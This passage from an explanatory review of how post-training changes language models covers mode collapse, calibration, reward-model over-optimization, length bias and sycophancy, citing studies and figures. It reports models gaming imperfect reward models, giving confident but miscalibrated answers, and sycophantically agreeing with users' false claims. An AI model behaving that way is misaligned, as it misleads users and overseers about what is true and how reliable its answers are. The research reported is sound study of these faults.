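Typicality bias also can't explain the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning, because no one compares answers at that stage. It plausibly contributes to mode collapse, but the evidence from Olmo 3 doesn't support treating it as the main cause in every model.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. The user asks the model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. This increases variety because a likely list of five contains different jokes, while the most likely single joke is always the same one.

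They tried this with several commercial and open models and scored the variety of the results from 0 to 100:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list of answers with probabilities made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. More than half of the gain came from asking for a list. Human judges also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Their ratings for jokes followed a similar pattern, with 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, a plain list made almost no difference (2.76, compared with 2.74 for single requests), but adding probabilities raised the rating to 3.06.

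*Verbalized Sampling* reports that having the model write out a range of answers recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. An AI judge rated the writing from the simplest version of this method somewhat lower in quality, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Writing out a range of answers is easier for the model than drawing one at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models cannot draw random samples from a distribution even when they can describe it.

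These results conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is in use. They tested one such change, making the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy and restored almost no variety. That rules out the reasoning format as the cause of the narrowing, but a different request can still produce answers that the model would otherwise rarely give.

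### When less variety is an improvement

A model that makes many different mistakes scores high on variety, so training that removes the mistakes lowers the score. To estimate how much this mattered, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety again among the correct answers only.

Less variety among correct answers accounted for under 10% of the total loss of variety on HumanEval, a programming test, and the rest came from eliminating wrong answers. It accounted for 38% of the loss on MBPP, another programming test, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 attempts right and the finished models about 15. The base model's correct answers already had little variety, amounting to only 1.7 distinct ones.

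Similar answers make repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve, but its extra attempts also added almost no new information.

Stories have no correct answer, so a loss of variety is harder to justify in them. Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's variety in story writing, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. The Think and Instruct models are better for a reader who wants one story. Similar stories are more of a problem for a teacher who asks for 30 of them, or for a publisher whose authors all use the same model.

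The Think line's loss of variety was even larger, at 78%, on prompts about contested values. A model that gives everyone much the same reply to such questions may favor one point of view, though the measure can't show which views have disappeared.

### Comparing models with people

A chat model can be less varied than its base model and still be more varied than people are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families with human answers. Its measure is the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. If people split evenly between two options, two people's answers match half the time. If a model chooses one option 90% of the time and the other 10%, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 1.64. A ratio above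 1 means the model is less varied than people, and below 1 means it is more varied.

On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the programs. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, while both Qwen models were more varied, with the lowest ratio at 0.74. Mistakes may account for some of the extra variety, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

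The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With enough data, all four moved toward the human level, whether they had started above or below it. On the surveys, about 3,000 examples brought typical ratios within 10% of that level, but smaller amounts could move a ratio further away. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it came back down.

This fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that supervised fine-tuning reproduces whatever variety its data contains. Skobelev and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are close enough to people's, its variety cannot differ much from theirs. That guarantee doesn't apply to RLHF, which trains the model to score highly rather than to match human frequencies. If the rewards favor a narrow set of answers, collecting more preference data won't widen that set.

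### Similar answers from different companies' models

Different chat models also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. They scored how similar two answers were using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

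DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself," though this match is less surprising because both models came from the same company. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may be using similar data or training on each other's output, but they didn't test either explanation. These figures also don't compare chat models with their base models, so they can't show how much of the resemblance comes from post-training.

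Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question how much the similarity scores mean. *Artificial Hivemind* compares its scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

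The best-known example in the study by Jiang and colleagues is a request for a metaphor about time. They described two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a reanalysis of data from 43 of the study's models, 90.2% of the answers used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a new test of 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. One dominant idea with many rare alternatives is arguably a clearer case of mode collapse than two groups would be.

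Asking for startling imagery or telling the model to avoid the obvious choice reduced this concentration. Across 12 topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Many people might also choose the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from a small group of online workers, but dropped the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

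## Does a chat model still predict text and people well?

Researchers have found that a chat model usually predicts both ordinary documents and people worse than its base model does, though not always. If post-training only made a model better at predicting text, the chat model should do at least as well on documents, and also on people, since so much text records what people say and choose.

### Ordinary documents

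The most direct test is to compare the next-token loss of a base model and an RLHF model built on it, using the same human-written text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) does this for the base models Llama 2 and OLMo and RLHF models built on them. It reports perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens at every step, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 8.

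The chat models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models on the nine test collections, which included Wikipedia, scientific papers and BBC news stories newer than the models. This was true even for collections of instructions with answers and of conversations with assistants, which are closest to what a chat model writes. When the researchers trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, the chat models still predicted it less well.

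Post-training could raise perplexity fairly harmlessly by sharpening the probabilities, as a low temperature does, without changing the order of the candidate tokens. Li and colleagues therefore also used a guessing game in which only the order counts. The model has to find the last word of a story passage, and its score is the number of wrong candidates it ranks above the right one. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters averaged 7.6 wrong guesses and its chat version 10.0. With 70 billion parameters, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6. Post-training had therefore changed the order too, although the larger chat model still got the word exactly right almost as often as its base model (66.5% of the time, against 67.6%).

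These comparisons combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Figures in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) suggest that either method can raise perplexity. On one collection of English text, a Falcon model's perplexity rose from 98 to 132 after supervised fine-tuning alone. A GPT-3.5 model with supervised fine-tuning scored 73, and another with RLHF scored 84. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two GPT-3.5 models, so that comparison is only a rough guide.

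The KL penalty does little to preserve the model's ability to predict text in general. It compares the chat model with the reference model only on answers the chat model writes during training, so its predictions of the text of a news story can drift without a penalty. Mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, counteracts the drift more directly.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Li and colleagues argue that some loss of this kind is fundamental. To write a long, coherent answer, a model needs to predict what it will write later, so it helps to stick to continuations it can control. But to predict other people's documents well, it has to keep all the uncertainty they contain.

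Li and colleagues found that chat models predict their own text with high confidence. On its own text, a chat model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed below 0.7 on theirs. On human-written text, the chat models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. The chat models also repeated themselves across answers. In 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60 on average. Li and colleagues think such shared passages work as an outline that keeps a long answer on course.

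This explains why a chat model's own answers might become predictable, but not why it should get worse at predicting a BBC story, which it doesn't have to plan. In principle, one model could write predictable answers to a user's questions and keep its original probabilities for all other text. Li and colleagues reply that a model of fixed size can't do both perfectly. That is plausible, but their experiments don't measure how much of the loss in prediction is unavoidable. They also tested few models and did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

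### Grammar and style

Chat models also continue human texts in a less human style than base models do. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model writing using 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, fiction, blogs and television scripts. The researchers gave six models about the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. The models were two Llama 3 base models, their chat versions, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

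The researchers counted 66 features of vocabulary and grammar that linguists use to tell kinds of writing apart. One is the present participial clause, which appears twice in a GPT-4o sentence they quote: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o used such clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often, and passives that name no agent about half as often. The Llama chat models also used more participial clauses and more of these nouns than the human authors, while the Llama base models stayed close to the human rates.

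The 70-billion-parameter chat model differed from human writing in much the same ways as the 8-billion one. A classifier using only the 66 features could tell a given model's text from human text 93% to 98% of the time. A simpler type of classifier was about as accurate for the chat models but only around 75% accurate for the base models.

The base models matched human averages but could still write badly. One repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single text. Reinhart and colleagues could not tell whether example answers, raters' preferences or something else had produced the chat models' style, because Meta and OpenAI had not documented their post-training in enough detail.

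Newer studies find similar habits but don't compare chat models with their base models. Essays that people wrote with a language model's help contained 14% more nouns and 50% fewer pronouns, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models tried to imitate particular people's reviews, and each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. To account for the variation in human writing, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides a model's distance from human text by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human writing.

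### How long people take to read a word

People slow down at words they don't expect, so a model's probabilities can help predict reading times. Researchers usually measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability given the words before it. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4.

Kuribayashi and colleagues first predicted reading times from the length and frequency of words, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. They tested 26 models on two sets of data, one from eye tracking and one from people who pressed a key to see each new word. Post-training had no consistent effect. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the improvement score fell from 10.3 to 9.0 on the eye-tracking data but rose from 6.4 to 7.1 on the other set. Falcon's scores rose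 on both sets.

These results are hard to interpret because base models that predict text better tend to predict reading times worse. Large models are trained on far more text than anyone reads, and they can predict words that would surprise a reader. Chat models predict text less well than their base models, so by this pattern they should predict reading times better. But in 32 of 34 comparisons, they predicted reading times less well than the trend among base models would suggest for the same perplexity. The researchers also tried instructions such as asking the model to predict the next word as a human would, but small base models still predicted reading times better.

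Later work supports the view that predicting text and predicting readers are different goals. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) trained models to fit reading times, and the models became worse at predicting text. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the models that best predict reading times resemble n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few words before it. Reading times are therefore weak evidence against chat models in particular, since the best base models also predict them poorly.

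### What people choose in games

The largest test with human decisions does show a clear difference. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, which they call aligned models. The task was to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds:

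- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
- In persuasion, a seller recommends a product of good or bad quality, and a buyer decides whether to trust the recommendation, 20 times over.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers.
- In the repeated matrix games, two players choose at the same time between two options for ten rounds. One of these games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

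The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to a decision, then recorded its next-token probabilities for words such as "accept" and "reject". In each pair of models, they judged the better one to be the model whose probabilities correlated more closely with what people had done. They left out pairs in which either model gave the decision words too little probability or both models predicted poorly. They made the same comparison on two simpler kinds of decision, games played only once and choices between two lotteries.

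| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the games with several rounds, the base models won 213 comparisons and the aligned models won 22. The prompt format doesn't explain this gap, because the base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both kinds of model received the same plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the aligned model's chat format. In bargaining, the gap was wider for larger models.

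The result reversed when there was no history to take into account. Aligned models won on all 12 types of one-shot game and, by 61 to 32, in the first round of bargaining. They lost by 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment biases a model toward what people should do over what they do. Raters reward answers that seem fair, cooperative and sensible. People often behave roughly as theory recommends in a single simple decision, so the biased model predicts them well. Over several rounds they bluff, hold grudges and return favors, and the bias makes the model's predictions worse.

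To check this, the researchers compared the models' predictions for one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The correlation with the equilibrium was 0.62 for people's choices, and it averaged 0.41 for the aligned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models' predictions. The aligned models' success on simple decisions is also evidence against the idea that post-training had just damaged the models in general.

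The evidence that base models predict repeated play better is strong, but the evidence for why is much weaker. The results also fit explanations that have little to do with norms. Textbooks discuss one-shot games at length, and an aligned model may be better at working out the payoffs. A base model may be better at continuing the pattern of a long record, including one player's habits, which would produce the same reversal after the first round. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training, and the people in the games were playing against language models, though they didn't know this for certain.

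### Probabilities and correct answers

A model's probabilities can also serve as a measure of confidence, which is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. To check this, researchers group a model's answers to many questions by the probability it assigned to each. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers in the 70% group are correct. A calibration curve plots the actual share of correct answers against the model's probability, so perfect calibration gives a diagonal line and overconfidence gives a curve below it. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers with an assigned probability of about 96% were correct only 55% of the time for GPT-3.5, compared with 93% for GPT-4.

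GPT-4 is also the best-known case of post-training damaging calibration. In 2023 tests on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence in its answers closely matched how often they were correct. The post-trained model's calibration was much worse.

More recent models show the same change. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. On average, accuracy rose from 68% for the base models to 73% for the chat models, while calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 6 percentage points to 22. Most of that increase remained when the researchers gave the chat models plain text without the chat format, so the training caused most of it. The increase in calibration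 error ranged from 5 points for the largest Llama model to 36 for the smallest Gemma model.

### Why next-token training gives calibrated answers

Multiple-choice questions are a special case because one token is the whole answer. In an open question, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different sequences of tokens with the same meaning. So in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

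In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest. Chat models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

The researchers attribute the base models' result to the pretraining loss, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a model gives its top answer 70% on a certain kind of question but that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss. Pretraining should make such an easy correction, provided the model can estimate from the question alone how its answers are likely to be distributed.

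Korbak and colleagues showed that, without a penalty for departing from the original model, a model earns the highest average reward by always giving the top-scoring answer. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the first of two answers is correct 70% of the time, but the model can't tell when. Always giving the first answer earns an average of 0.70, while giving it 70% of the time earns only 0.58. Training for reward can therefore push the model's probability of giving that answer toward 100%, even though the answer is still correct only 70% of the time. A reward model that learns which answer people usually prefer can have the same effect.

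A comparison of three models based on Mistral 7B fits this account. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that calibration depends on the type of loss as well as the data.

Calibration can also suffer without post-training. Base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples ended in other answers. Nakkiran and colleagues had expected poor calibration in this setting, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

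### Confidence stated in words

Users don't see token probabilities. They see what the model writes, such as "I'm 90% sure", which is part of the answer and can be well or badly calibrated on its own account. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested both kinds of confidence. After the first test, they presented each of the four options in turn and either read off the probability of the token "true" or asked the model to state its confidence. The table gives the average calibration error for the six models, in percentage points:

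| Measure of confidence | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 6 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" for each option | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 50 |

Stated confidence was much less reliable than token probabilities in both base and chat models, and post-training made the problem worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a contrasting 2023 finding that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

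Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. The researchers showed the chat models identical answers, either as the assistant's own message or as part of the user's. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the calibration error by the same amount, without retraining.

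Scoring rules may also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help a model's score. Developers who train for such scores will tend to get models that guess.

### Describing chances and acting on them

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish overconfidence in an answer from a model's failure to produce outputs in the proportions the user asks for. The second fault can occur even when there is no fact to get wrong.

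*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, from July 2026, tests whether chat models can give answers with specified probabilities. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and made 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B, so its answer did depend on which option was supposed to be more common. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

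The error is the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. For the 70–30 instruction, the error is 0.30, because 30% of the answers should have been B. Across five such tasks, eight prompting methods that asked for one answer at a time, including some that warned the model of its bias or asked it to reason step by step, had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. Two methods that asked for the whole distribution had average errors of 0.03.

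Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In some cases, the model preferred one option so strongly that reaching a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2. Asking the model to choose randomly doesn't work either. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

Base models made smaller errors on a similar set of five tasks:

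| Model family | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Human feedback can't be the whole cause, since Mistral's developers describe only supervised fine-tuning for their chat model. In the OLMo 2 family, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. More training alone doesn't explain the increase either, since a version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining, mostly for programming, had an error of 0.17, slightly below its base. One exception to the general pattern was a 70–30 choice on which the Llama chat model had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base.

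The fault matters for researchers who use chat models in place of survey respondents. They usually give the model a description of a person, with details such as age, sex and education, ask it a question, and add up the answers across many descriptions. The study tried this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The researchers repeated some combinations of person and question 50 times each. In 57% of these, the model gave the same answer every time, although real people who fit one description would often disagree. The totals differed from the survey results by 0.46 on average. The error fell to 0.22 when the researchers asked the model once per question for the whole distribution of answers, without describing anyone. This method was more accurate even when they based the descriptions on people who had taken the surveys.

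## What does a model pick up from its raters' tastes and errors?

RLHF rewards answers that a reward model predicts raters will prefer, and both the raters and the reward model make mistakes. Raters may choose an answer for its confident tone, or miss an error they had no time to check. The reward model may mispredict what raters like, for example by scoring answers higher for length itself because longer answers won slightly more often in its data. Training makes whatever raises the score more common, whether or not it improves the answer. A weak KL penalty magnifies small differences in reward, so even a slight bias can have a large effect.

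### When a higher score means a worse answer

If training pushes too hard against an imperfect reward model, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people to grade answers throughout training, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used up to 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

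They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter assistant against the smaller models. One method was PPO, without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the curves:

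best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 with a gold score of 1 and returns to 0, its starting value, at d = 4. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and returns to 0 at 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

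Random noise in the scores doesn't easily explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score would still mean half a point more quality on average. Either the noise must have some other shape, or the smaller models must be systematically wrong about the kinds of answer that training produces.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the starting model. It only had the effect of stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. That effect can still be useful, since contractors rated InstructGPT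 poorly when it was trained without the penalty.

The study's main limitation is that its gold model only estimates people's preferences. The experiment shows how far training on one reward model can diverge from what another would score highly, and the curve for real raters could peak earlier or later.

Later work has made the role of the data more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method can then improve average quality by more than roughly

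σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM)),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the ceiling is 3.7σ, and a KL divergence above 6.9 brings no further gain. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the ceiling rises only to 4.8σ and the useful divergence to 11.5. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the predicted dependence on M fit the results closely. More preference data therefore does help, but with steeply diminishing returns.

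Another remedy is to combine several reward models, since they are less likely to all overrate the same bad answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) takes this approach, noting that developers can't always use a larger reward model instead.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models overvalue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of preferences. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. They measured win rates against the supervised model, using AI judges to simulate human raters.

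| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | General | Technical | Conversation |
| Source of preferences | Human raters | Website upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
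| Win rate, longest of 8 supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, the only dataset labeled by human raters, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. In all three settings, a reward that ignored content did about as well as the learned reward model.

The judges may also favor length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave an average of 141 tokens and a 48% win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to add content to make its answers longer. Without the penalty, the length-only model's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

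Attempts to remove the bias toward longer answers had mixed results. Rescaling the rewards during PPO cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and judges liked them almost as much, but on the other two datasets the same change made judges like the answers less. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed most of the correlation between length and reward, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. A form of data augmentation worked better, reducing the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 without lowering accuracy.

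These were small, early models, and length doesn't account for all the gains from preference training in general. After DPO, for example, Tülu 3 scored much higher on a chat test that corrects for length.

### Lists, jargon and overused words

To compare the preferences of reward models and people directly, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. In one example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models and three AI judges chose between the same answers.

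The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. A feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with one strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. For vague answers and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. But people liked lists nearly as much as the reward models did, so a chat model that turns everything into bullet points may be reproducing its raters' taste quite accurately.

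Part of the bias was already in the training data. In a sample of the comparisons used to train the four reward models, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The preference for jargon was slight, and it disappeared when people judged pairs that differed only in jargon, so jargon may have appeared more often in answers that were better for other reasons.

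Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding comparisons in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature and the preferred one didn't. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not favored these features more than people did and the new data overcorrected them. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The researchers tested only the corrected reward models, not chat models trained with them.

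A similar bias might explain why chat models overuse words such as "delve". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines the influence of human feedback on this habit. A single word rarely decides which answer a rater prefers, but with a weak KL penalty even a slight preference can make a feature much more common. However, raters' preference for familiar text should, if anything, count against an uncommon word. Supervised fine-tuning is another possible cause, since it would produce the same habit if the example answers used the word often.

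### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a more serious problem than wordiness because it can make answers wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave an argument more praise if the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

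To find out whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was one of the most predictive features, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

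The researchers also tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

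Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. Best-of-n sampling from another model reduced both repeated mistakes and answers that changed to match the user's beliefs. Responses were consistently less sycophantic when a request for truthful answers was added to the conversation that the reward model scored, which suggests a simple partial remedy.

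Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute to sycophancy too. A base model learns from a lot of text in which people agree with each other, so we should expect some deference. But the model they tested at that point had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how sycophantic the base model was.

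### Does RLHF amplify sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula for the ideal model to show that feedback training increases agreement with false claims exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. Suppose β is 0.1 and agreeing answers always score 0.1 more than corrections. A model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterward. A model that started at 1% would rise to only 2.7%, so a model that is already sure of the facts is fairly safe from this effect.

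The researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This mix may explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise and others fall. In the one comparison that included a model trained by PPO, it was more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from.

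In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies often counted all agreement as sycophancy, even though agreeing with a user who is right is a good answer. They graded answers from three human preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

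| Preference data | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
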